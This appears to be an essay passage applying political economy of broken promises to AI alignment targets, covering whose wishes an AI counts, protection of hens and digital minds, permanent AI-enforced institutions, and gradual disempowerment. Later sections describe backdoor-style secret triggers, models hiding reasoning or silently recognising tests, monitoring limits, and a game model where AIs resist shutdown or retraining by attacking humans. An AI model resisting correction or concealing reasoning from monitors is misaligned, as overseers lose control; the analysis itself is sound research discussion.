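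An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create enormous numbers of easily pleased minds and neglect everyone else. Moret would therefore have the AI follow, at each moment, the idealized wishes of those who exist at that moment. New beings' wishes would count as soon as they existed, so those already included would know that creating a mind also meant giving it influence.

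Moret presents this foresight as a safeguard, but it could also close the base to new members. In the earlier example, the elite kept out the middle class because the middle class would then have admitted the poor. Members of Moret's base would have a similar reason to create only minds that agreed with them, or to create none. This would spare some beings a life of suffering, but an independent-minded digital being might never get the chance to join.

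Moret is unsure whether anyone should attempt the proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. An error could even reverse its goal, making it work against what sentient beings want. If powerful people strongly prefer a humans-only base, pressing for a wider one could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. The argument about enfranchisement under threat gives a reason to expect that backlash, since people who can fight over the AI would give up influence to beings that can't.

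### Cederborg on wishes about other people

Being in the base may not be enough to keep anyone safe. In one version of CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen by lottery, will decide everything. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this arrangement rewards people who want to hurt others.

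Suppose that 99 per cent of people want a pleasant future, worth 1 to each of them, while the other 1 per cent want to torment everyone else, which is worth −100 to each victim. For a member of the majority, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The majority would prefer nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources in return for leaving everyone else alone. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the CEV article accepting that this is reason enough not to use such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

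Without the lottery, a majority can do as it likes. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes a united 51 per cent who would mildly enjoy hurting the other 49. In ordinary politics they would probably leave the minority alone, because oppressing it could start a civil war. A powerful enough AI could oppress the minority for them without loss or risk. The minority would keep its votes but lose the de facto power that makes a majority cautious.

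Adding up people's preferences can give one person outsized influence. One method rescales each person's ratings of outcomes so that everyone's ratings vary equally. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and an ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the rest. After rescaling, the gap between a good outcome and a bad one is 2 points for that person, but 1,000 points for Bob, who can tolerate only one outcome. Bob therefore has as much influence as 500 ordinary people who oppose him. His influence grows with the number of outcomes, so with enough of them he could outweigh all of humanity.

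Cederborg argues that these failures all occur because the AI adopts wishes about a person, called Steve, who has almost no influence over which wishes it adopts. An AI clever enough to get around other protections could harm Steve if its goals led it to, so Steve needs protection when the AI acquires its goals. Cederborg suggests counting a wish about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it.

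This rule is incompatible with doing what a group wants. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. Dave and the others agree about everything else, and nobody has views about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him real influence over wishes about him will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that designers who want to protect individuals have to give up the idea of an AI that carries out humanity's collective will.

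Some readers argue that if there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person, a small chance of torture gives fanatics less leverage. Cederborg answers that the advantage remains on a smaller scale, because others will concede more to stop someone who sincerely wants to do more harm. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests excluding fanatics, and doubts that anyone would still favour eternal torture after reflection. Cederborg replies that among those who remained, whoever most wanted to hurt others would still have the advantage.

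Another commenter points out that strong parties will bargain only if they gain more from it than from using force. A government with a large army might prefer to coerce weaker opponents, as a tough regime does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of repression. In that case, the weak could not win equal weight for every living person by negotiating.

Developers may also never build an AI with any of these targets. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* expects them to build AI that follows instructions instead. Cederborg answers that this only postpones the choice, since the people giving the instructions could later use that AI to help build one with its own target.

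Cederborg's rule covers members of the group from which the AI takes its goals, so it does not protect a hen outside that group. Extending the rule to hens would protect them from malice but not from neglect. People who want cheap eggs may have no wishes about hens, and a rule that screened out hostile wishes about hens would still allow the wish for cheap eggs.

### Four ways to provide for beings outside the group

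Moret and Cederborg mainly ask whose wishes should count, and for what. The beings affected also need to know whether they can rely on the arrangement. A commitment problem arises when people who made a promise later stand to gain by breaking it, they are still free to do so, and no one can make them keep it.

Designers could provide for hens in at least four ways, one of which has two versions. The predictions below are new inferences from the political theory, and nobody has tested them on an AI. They assume the AI faithfully pursues whatever target it has.

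| How the target treats hens | Can people go back on it after launch? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Concern derived from people's idealized wishes | Yes, if the AI recalculates those wishes | Treatment follows people's current concern |
| A fixed term for hens' welfare | No | Protection lasts, and so do its mistakes |
| A term that people can amend | Yes, if enough of them agree | Protection lasts while it is cheap |
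| Voting weight that people can revoke | Yes, if enough of them agree | The vote lasts while others need it or fear losing their own |
| Voting weight that people cannot revoke | No | Its value depends on the voting rule and the size of the share |

When concern for hens comes only from people's idealized wishes, nobody has promised hens anything. If the AI works out those wishes once and acts on the result forever, people can't change course later. Hens still face a large risk, because nobody knows in advance how much idealized humans will care about them, but the risk is of an unlucky outcome rather than of someone in power breaking a promise.

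However, Yudkowsky intends CEV as a starting procedure that can rewrite or replace itself in later rounds, not as a single calculation. Each round reopens the question of how to treat hens, and hens can't punish anyone whose concern has faded. If looking after them now takes more resources, or the base has new members who care less, the theory predicts that they will fare badly, even if they did well before.

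Suppose designers give hens' suffering a fixed weight in an AI's target, and nobody can change it after launch. People may come to resent what they give up for the hens, but they can't remove the weight, so the hens no longer depend on their goodwill. Any commitment problem comes before launch, when designers who have promised animal charities such a weight can still drop it.

The theory predicts that fixed terms will come mainly from people who care a great deal now and distrust their successors. They would also have to give those terms enough weight, since in the earlier tax example the rich paid nothing if they cared too little about the poor.

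Yudkowsky leaves rights out of the starting procedure for fear of getting them wrong, and estimates that someone who wrote down ten would make a mistake in at least three. For example, if the designers measured suffering in hens by how much noise the hens made, the AI might breed silent hens. People would be unable to correct this measure, and the hens, having no vote, could not demand a better one.

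If people can amend the term, they can correct such mistakes, but they can also withdraw the protection. All three conditions for a commitment problem can then hold, as they did for Britain's law on foreign aid. The theory predicts that hens will keep their protection while it takes few resources and lose it when people want those resources for something else.

The amendment rule affects how soon this happens. If a bare majority can change the term, it protects hens little more than the majority's current concern would. If a change takes three quarters of the votes, slightly more than a quarter of the members can block it. Hens would then depend on a committed minority rather than the average person, which could help them a good deal. But the minority might trade its opposition for something it wanted more.

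The 2004 paper's rules for combining wishes mostly make it easier to block an action than to take one, which would help to preserve an existing term. But Yudkowsky worries that such rules would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve, and he considers letting a strong enough majority rewrite the whole procedure without compromising. That would make it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but harder for anyone outside the base to rely on what the programmers wrote.

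### What a small share of the vote is worth

Voting weight would give hens some influence of their own. Suppose their idealized wishes get 5 per cent of the weight in every decision, and a delegate votes on their behalf.

Under majority rule, the theory predicts that this share is worthless, because a united human majority can always ignore it. The 15 poor voters who faced 20 rich ones in the earlier example were in the same position. Hens could do better if humans were divided, say 48 to 47, because each side would then want the hens' 5 per cent, much as white politicians in the South wanted Black votes after 1965. But the two sides could also compromise with each other and leave the hens out.

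If decisions have to be unanimous, even a share of 1 per cent gives hens a veto. The value of that veto depends on what happens when there is no agreement. If the AI does nothing for anyone until everybody agrees, the hens' delegate can hold out for an end to cages. But humans have much less reason to offer anything if they can carry on comfortably while the hens stay in cages.

A small share is also valuable when the parties bargain knowing that a lottery will decide if they fail to agree. Suppose humans value a future in which they decide everything at 100, and one in which the hens' delegate decides everything at 40. If the hens have a 5 per cent chance of deciding, the lottery is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97 to the humans. They will accept a loss of up to 3 to avoid it, so if ending cages would reduce the value of their future by 2, they will offer to end cages. The hens' delegate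 will accept if it prefers a certain end to cages over a 5 per cent chance of getting everything it wants.

But if the delegate wanted revenge, and humans valued that outcome at −500, the lottery would be worth only 70 to humans, and they would give up as much as 30 to avoid it. As Cederborg warned, a lottery that makes a small share valuable to peaceful beings makes it even more valuable to vengeful ones.

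Moret's argument also depends on the voting rule. Moret expects victims' wishes to prevent mass suffering because the victims would be so numerous and feel so strongly. That is plausible if the AI adds up wishes by number and strength. If it counts everyone's wishes equally, however strong they are, a large and indifferent population can outvote a small one in agony.

A vote that people can revoke has the same weakness as a term in the AI's goals that they can amend. Hens won't form parties or unions to defend their vote, and people could take it away without using force.

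Members of a small human minority might still vote to keep the hens in, fearing that the majority would expel them next. They would have much less reason to do so if everyone saw the line between humans and hens as obvious, so that expelling the hens led nobody to expect that another group would follow.

If nobody can revoke the vote, hens can count on keeping it. But this also makes humans less willing to grant it, because they could never undo a mistake about what hens want. With digital minds, they would also worry that someone might make a billion copies of one to win a vote.

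### Whether idealized concern is a promise at all

A supporter of CEV could object that these predictions treat a settled preference as if it were a promise. The ruler in the grain example wanted to keep the harvest and would have given any of it up only under pressure. People who have learned everything relevant and still want hens to live well don't need pressure. They would look after hens for the same reason they look after their own children.

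This is correct if idealized concern is strong enough and leads to the same treatment whenever the AI consults it. People would then never gain by abandoning hens, so no commitment problem would arise. CEV is also meant to anticipate changes of heart. If people would later be horrified by a decision, Yudkowsky wants the AI to change it now. He guesses that the procedure's successor will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that people can't repeal if they change their minds. Such a bill would be a fixed term that the group created through its idealized concern.

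But a stable preference doesn't guarantee stable treatment, because circumstances can change, as they did for the ruler between spring and autumn. People might treat hens much worse if the cost of keeping them well rose tenfold, even if their concern for hens stayed the same. Even if each person's idealized wishes never changed, births and deaths could change the balance of wishes in the base each time the AI recalculated it.

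Anyone acting for the hens can also only forecast how much humans would care about them after far more reflection than any human has managed. If the forecast is wrong, the hens will have no remedy, even though nobody will have broken a promise. Irrevocable voting weight or a well-written fixed term would give them some protection against both a bad forecast and humans later changing their minds.

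### Who is likely to get a vote

Beings most need a vote when others care little about them, or may stop caring, and when they can't defend themselves. These same conditions give others little reason to offer them one. People who care little about hens won't want to give them weight, and can refuse safely because hens will never fight over the AI. The beings that most need a vote are thus predicted to be the least likely to get one. This prediction is a new inference, but it follows closely from Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

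Powerful governments could expect a say because they might otherwise stop the project. Babies could expect one because they have parents and because a boundary that excluded them would be harder to agree on. Owners might demand something for their pet dogs, although dogs need it less than hens do.

There are some historical exceptions. Men gave wives economic rights partly for their daughters' sake, and parties gave women the vote when they expected to gain from it. A group that cares a lot about hens today might likewise give them irrevocable weight in case its concern fades. But people have no family ties to hens, and a party that wanted the hens' support would have to know how the AI would idealize them. The digital minds Moret worries about have a further disadvantage, because most of them won't exist until after the designers have chosen the base.

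## Whether the AI itself can guarantee the promise

Lenders could not force James I to repay them, because he could dismiss the judges. A powerful AI might be able to enforce promises that no court could. If an AI reliably pursued a target that included a clause about hens' suffering, and nobody could override it, the clause would bind governments and majorities as firmly as a court binds a debtor. Hens would then need neither a vote nor the power to revolt. In that case, the central part of the comparison with nineteenth-century elites would no longer hold, since the elites' promises failed because nobody could enforce them.

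An enforcer like this would also change the bargain in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. When crises are rare, the elite extends the vote only because it can't bind itself to a moderate permanent tax. If an AI enforced that tax, the elite could keep power without extending the vote. The poor would be worse off, because they would get only slightly more than a revolution would bring them, which is less than they would get under democracy. A selfish elite would still have no reason to promise anything to a group that never posed a threat. But a group that people care about today might keep the benefits of that concern permanently.

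### How an AI could keep a promise for ever

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this kind of permanence is feasible if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think people could then use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

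Such an institution would first need an accurate record of its values. Later readers of a written law have to guess what its authors would have thought about new cases. An institution could instead store entire AI minds that had discussed the law with its authors at length, and consult them about hard cases. Keeping copies in many places would protect the record from accidents. If each copy had a 1 per cent chance of damage in a given year, independently of the others, a majority of three copies would be damaged in the same year about three times in 10,000 years, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. However, every copy would share any mistake in the original.

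The institution would also have to keep its original goals. AI systems learn as they work, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, testing copies of them in simulated situations, and having systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed.

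Finally, the institution would have to survive its opponents. Governments have fallen because leaders died, soldiers changed sides or foreign armies invaded. AI systems don't age, and an institution that ran on them would not depend on human soldiers. If it already dominated the world militarily, it would have the resources to watch anyone who might threaten it.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that being able to choose an AI's goals could solve commitment problems. Rival groups could together design a system that embodied a compromise, then give it the power to enforce the compromise on them all. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about preserving the record of the compromise but less confident about preventing drift, since they can't identify every possible cause of it. They also assume that researchers have learned how to give AI the goals they intend, and they argue only that such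 institutions are possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

A more recent essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, argues that if AI greatly speeds up technological progress, several ways of making arrangements last could arrive in quick succession. It estimates a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years. The people who wrote the first permanent clauses might then have little time to discover who they had left out.

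### Promises made before the AI exists

An AI can't enforce a promise that its builders make before they launch it. Suppose animal charities agree to stop opposing a new data centre, and in return the developer promises to give hens' suffering a fixed weight in its next system. Once the data centre is running, the developer no longer needs the charities and can leave that weight out. The data centre corresponds to the channel in the grain example, and the developer has the same reason to default as the ruler.

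A company is at least subject to the courts, so the charities could ask for a contract with a large penalty. The contract would help until launch, provided the charities were still willing to sue. A government building its own AI would be closer to the position of James I.

The people who choose the target can change their minds or their jobs. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move to the AI company Anthropic to help design the "character/constitution/spec" of its model, Claude. Developers also replace their models frequently, and each replacement is another chance to drop a clause. If each new version had a 5 per cent chance of omitting the clause about hens, the clause would probably be gone by the fourteenth.

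Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start. Its founders could make it stable enough to last a few decades and strengthen it during that time. Such an institution would be easier to set up, but people would also have decades in which to abandon the hens.

### What outsiders can check

A commitment device changes other people's behaviour only if they believe it exists. Suppose the ruler in the grain example announces that a neighbouring king is holding a bond, which the ruler will forfeit if the peasants aren't paid. Digging costs the peasants three sacks and the payment is five, so they should dig only if they think the bond is at least 60 per cent likely to be real. A ruler without a bond would make the same announcement, so the peasants need some way to check.

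Hens would benefit from a clause whether or not anyone could inspect it. Inspection matters to people who must base a decision on the clause, such as a charity deciding whether to end its campaign or a rival country deciding whether to accept an AI that is supposed to care about its citizens.

An inspector could look for the relevant instruction in the code of ordinary software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains that an ordinary program does things because a person specifically programmed them in, and that generative AI is different. Developers can publish the goals they want a model to have, but outsiders still need evidence that the model has them.

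One source of evidence is the model's behaviour in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. AISI cites several recent incidents, including one during its own testing. Even a system that passed every test might behave differently on an input that the testers couldn't produce. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to recognize. Someone who wanted to cancel the hens' protection secretly could use those factors as the signal.

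Inspectors can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the research behind AISI's warning, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

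Interpretability researchers try to look inside the model instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to put the numbers that represent the model's internal state into words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from those words. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must contain. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested but hadn't said so. But the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

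Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic works on such tools, says that improving, evaluating and deploying them is more urgent because written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. The team used to focus on explaining models completely, but now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

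Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, inspection may improve quickly. An inspector would still have to work out from individual neurons how much weight a system gives to hens, and how that weight would affect its choices in a situation that has never occurred.

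In January 2026 Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that gave hens a little less weight than its developer had promised would probably be much harder to catch. Anthropic was also checking its own models, whereas a suspicious outsider would need access to the model and proof that the developer was running the same one. For now, a developer could keep its promise to the hens and still be unable to prove it.

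### Who decides the cases nobody foresaw

Even a clause that everyone could verify would not cover every situation. Contracts between firms have the same problem. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book sells so well that the publisher wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second printing, whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. On this view, owning something means having the right to decide about it wherever no contract applies.

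*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal, but ten years later the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, which nobody had thought to specify. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for cleaner coal, because the plant can't easily buy from anyone else. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, the plant's owner could order the cleaner coal.

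*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory to the problem of specifying what an AI should do. The theory also helps to explain what a vote could add to a clause. A being given concern but no vote can have specific rights, such as a fixed weight for its suffering. A co-decider has part of the residual right, and so some say in whatever the clause doesn't settle.

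Suppose designers write a clause against suffering, and define suffering as a state that a being tries to escape. A century later, engineers build digital minds that can't try to escape anything, because a separate program makes all their choices. Their internal states otherwise resemble those of an animal in pain. These minds don't suffer under the definition, but they might be in the kind of state the clause was apparently meant to prevent.

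Suppose the minds' work is worth 10 to humans but harms the minds by 6, and humans could prevent the harm by redesigning the minds at a cost of 2. If humans hold the residual right, they will redesign the minds only if they give the minds' harm at least a third as much weight as their own interests. If a delegate for the minds holds the right, the delegate can forbid the work until humans redesign the minds. Humans will agree, because they still gain 8.

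In Grossman and Hart's model, who held the right would not affect this decision, because the two sides would bargain and the minds would pay humans between 2 and 6 to carry out the redesign. But the minds own nothing, so they can't pay. Hart describes a similar failure in a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which a manager without money can't pay an investor not to interfere with what the manager values. Beings with nothing to trade therefore depend more than firms do on who decides the unforeseen cases.

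A promise by humans to use their discretion only for the minds' benefit would be weak, for a reason Grossman and Hart explain. An owner who buys another firm can't commit to intervening only when that would help, because residual rights are the powers that nobody could describe in advance. An AI could enforce a general instruction to act in the minds' interest, but someone would still have to decide whether these minds had any interests.

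Giving the minds this right would take it away from humans. In Hart's example, a mine manager who needs the plant owner's permission for every improvement has less reason to think of any. People who needed a delegate's permission might likewise stop creating new kinds of mind, including happy ones. The comparison with firms shouldn't go much further, though, because the economists' results about who should own what depend on investments that each side makes beforehand, and hens don't make any.

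One compromise is to transfer control only in certain circumstances. Hart cites a study of venture capital by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors often gain control of a start-up when its earnings fall below an agreed level and give up most of their control when it does very well. Designers could similarly give the hens' delegate a vote whenever some measure of hens' welfare fell too low. But they would have to choose the measure in advance, and if it were based on attempts to escape, the unforeseen minds would never get a vote.

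The AI might instead fill the gaps by consulting the stored minds that Finnveden and colleagues describe. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution and treating their views as decisive. This would always produce an answer, but it would give the residual right to the founders. The new minds would do well if the founders turned out to care about them, but would otherwise have no remedy.

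### Permanent mistakes

An AI that enforced a list of rights for ever would also enforce any mistakes in it. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who wrote down ten rights would get at least three wrong. If each clause independently has a 30 per cent chance of containing a mistake, a list of five has only about a one in six chance of being entirely right.

Suppose a correct clause is worth 1 unit a year to hens and a mistaken one is worth nothing. If people can amend the clause, they soon correct any mistake, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that they abolish it for good. It lasts about 100 years on average, so it is worth about 100 units in total. A permanent clause with a 30 per cent chance of being mistaken is worth 0.7 units a year on average, so its expected total passes 100 units after about 143 years. Over a very long future, permanence looks attractive even though the clause may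 well be wrong.

This changes if a mistaken clause does active harm, as it would if an AI satisfied a badly chosen measure by breeding hens that suffered silently. When the harm is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct clause, a permanent clause does more harm than good on average, and the loss grows every year the clause lasts.

It may be better to wait before making a clause permanent. Suppose people keep it amendable for 20 years and use the time to reduce the chance of a mistake to 5 per cent. The clause has an 82 per cent chance of surviving that long, so the chance of ending up with a correct permanent clause is about 78 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if they had made it permanent at once. But this assumes that people will still want to make it permanent after 20 years. If their concern fades in the meantime, they may prefer to keep it amendable, and the commitment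 problem returns.

Another, more immediate reason to keep targets correctable is that developers who can't guarantee their systems will behave as intended need to be able to repair them. A system that resists every attempt to change its clause about hens will resist its developers' repairs as well as a later majority's attempts to repeal the clause. To allow repairs but block repeal, it would have to tell the two apart, and people may sincerely disagree about whether a given change is a repair or a repeal.

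Finnveden and colleagues worry about institutions with badly chosen or inflexible values, but they also think some stability may be necessary to protect human rights or democracy. They suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few accepted sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The AI would then protect the procedure for changing a clause rather than the clause's exact wording. This lets people correct mistakes, but hens' safety would again depend on who takes part in the procedure.

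### What is left for the vote to do

If an AI could be trusted to enforce hens' right to vote for ever, it could also be trusted to enforce a clause about their suffering for ever. In nineteenth-century states, a vote was better than a promise partly because voters could form parties and unions to defend their vote. A perfectly reliable AI would make that defence unnecessary for both the vote and the clause, so any advantage of the vote would have to come from using it to amend and interpret clauses.

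The size of this advantage depends partly on who casts the vote. Designers would have built the hens' delegate to work out what hens would want. If they gave it the same mistaken idea of suffering that they wrote into the clause, it would misjudge the unforeseen cases too, and making its vote permanent would make that mistake permanent. A being that can speak for itself is better placed, because it can tell the others about harms the designers never imagined and use its vote if they don't listen.

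## Promises to people and AI systems with little bargaining power

Most adults, unlike hens, can speak and vote for themselves, but a good deal of their bargaining power comes from work that AI may take over. An AI system with interests might also speak for itself, though the law treats it as the property of the company that made it. Several writers on AI have applied political economy research on broken promises to these two groups, and some of their recommendations conflict.

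### Workers whom nobody needs

In the Acemoglu–Robinson model, the elite shares power because the poor can sometimes overthrow it. Acemoglu and Robinson later added that industrialization gave the elite less to lose by sharing power. A factory is harder to divide among the poor than a landed estate, its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, and employers benefit from tax-funded schools.

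Full automation would undo much of this. Owners would no longer need educated workers. A strike achieves nothing if nobody depends on the strikers' work, and machines that could disperse any crowd would make revolt hopeless. The rich would also have more to fear from voters, because most people would live on public payments and could vote for larger ones without disrupting production. In the model's terms, the chance of a crisis would fall to zero while democracy became more expensive for the elite. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) likewise argues that democracy has been historically rare and depends on conditions that may not last.

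*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup and without any AI trying to seize it. Governments now need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse orders, and they may stop supporting a government that mistreats their families. As AI takes over this work, the government needs its citizens less and can watch them more closely. Elections may continue, but politicians come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Many of these changes would be welcome at first, since they could reduce crime and petty corruption and improve services.

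Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil, so its government has less reason than most to make its people productive. In 2022 the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. If that share rose towards 75 per cent because AI companies had replaced wage earners as the main taxpayers, Drago and Laine would expect governments to invest less in their citizens.

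Oil wealth has led to very different results, even under autocrats. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who provides welfare to prevent revolt can always return to repression, and that a government with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat early.

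When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those with strong democracies did not. This supports the view that good institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their experience is only partial evidence about voters whom the state doesn't need at all.

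### A vote without the power to strike or revolt

Suppose two countries automate all work and pay everyone a comfortable income. In the first, people keep the vote, while in the second, a few owners control the government and have promised to keep paying. The owners' promise has a commitment problem. In the first country, anyone who wants to end the payments has to win an election, rig it or ignore the result.

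Voters used to deter attempts to take away their vote partly through their de facto power. French workers in 1850 and Black Southerners after Reconstruction lost the vote when they could no longer defend it. A vote without that power is less secure, but it may still be much safer than a promise. Suppose that, on average, a defeated government tries to stay in office once every 50 years. If soldiers and officials stop nine attempts in ten, elections last about 500 years on average. If machines obey whoever is in office and only half of the attempts fail, elections last about 100 years. A promise of income that has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year lasts about 20 years on average. These invented numbers illustrate how a vote could lose most of its security and still protect people better than a promise.

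An army of machines that obeyed only a lawfully elected government would never stage a coup, so voters might be safer than they are today. But if the army obeyed the president personally, a president who lost an election could use it to stay in office, and there would be no human soldiers to refuse the order. Voters therefore have good reason to settle the chain of command while the state still needs them.

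They could also keep the vote but lose control of what they vote for. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but can pay to change people's opinions. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite moves society faster towards division, where a small shift in opinion can change which side has the majority. With two competing elites, polarization could rise, or it could fall because each elite may want to unite the public behind its own views to shut out the other. Competition would thus give voters some protection, though not necessarily control over their own opinions.

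Depending on the state for an income creates a further danger. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government distributing most of the wealth from AI would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost theirs over the government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving people leverage similar to workers' power to withhold labour. For example, every citizen could hold a digital key to a small part of the country's data centres, so that enough people acting together could shut down part of the economy. But the keys would help only as long as the government couldn't disable them.

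### Whether abundance makes promises easier to keep

If AI makes society vastly richer, the rich might share simply because it costs them so little. The earlier example of an elite that cares about the poor can be extended to test this. In that example, a rich person had 11 times the income of a poor one, and gave nothing unless they valued each poor person's well-being at least one eleventh as much as their own.

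Suppose automation raises the rich person's income to 1,100 while each of four poor people still has 1. The rich person now starts to give once that weight reaches one in 1,100. With a weight of only 1 per cent, they would give each poor person about 9.6, raising each poor person's income to about 10.6 and leaving themselves with about 1,062.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gives the reply some support. It models how AI affects different classes of worker, and derives taxes and payments that would leave nobody worse off and would not reduce growth. But whoever controls the gains may not share them, even if everyone could benefit.

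The calculation also assumes that extra income matters less to the rich as they get richer. That is plausible for someone buying food and houses, but perhaps not for a government in an arms race or an owner who wants to settle other planets. Drago and Laine make this objection when they argue that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point. If extra income remained just as useful to the rich, growing richer would not make them any more willing to share.

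Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but expect incentives to outweigh them in the end. In their example from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so small elites with bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed large numbers of ordinary people to be armed, and power became less concentrated. Such changes may take long enough for voters to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People who noticed they were losing power might use what remained of it to slow that progress, though Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't.

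### Why an AI might not believe a promise of good treatment

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a group that could still fight, made up of AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with ours. These systems could do great harm but would not be certain to win. The law lets a company delete or retrain such a system, and the company has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI then has reason to resist, because its goals will go unmet if it is shut down.

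Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, and an attack by AIs means permanently removing humans from power. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

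Humans could promise not to delete AIs while still making them work almost entirely for human purposes. In the model, obedient AIs then get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

This peace is fragile because it depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide, since the AIs need at least 1,000 to obey and humans at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement. The promise is also hard to believe because humans would gain 1,500 by breaking it later, and AIs that foresee this will attack first. The poor in the 2000 model reject a promise of transfers for much the same reason. If the AIs are growing stronger, humans have another reason to strike while they can still win.

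### Contracts and property instead of votes

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war would face no court. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine formula for computing time. In their example, goods worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer sell for 3. Each side ends up with 3, compared with 1 without the trade.

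After 1,667 such deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. This gives humans a selfish reason to respect the AIs' rights, as the ruler in the grain example had when the channel needed digging every year.

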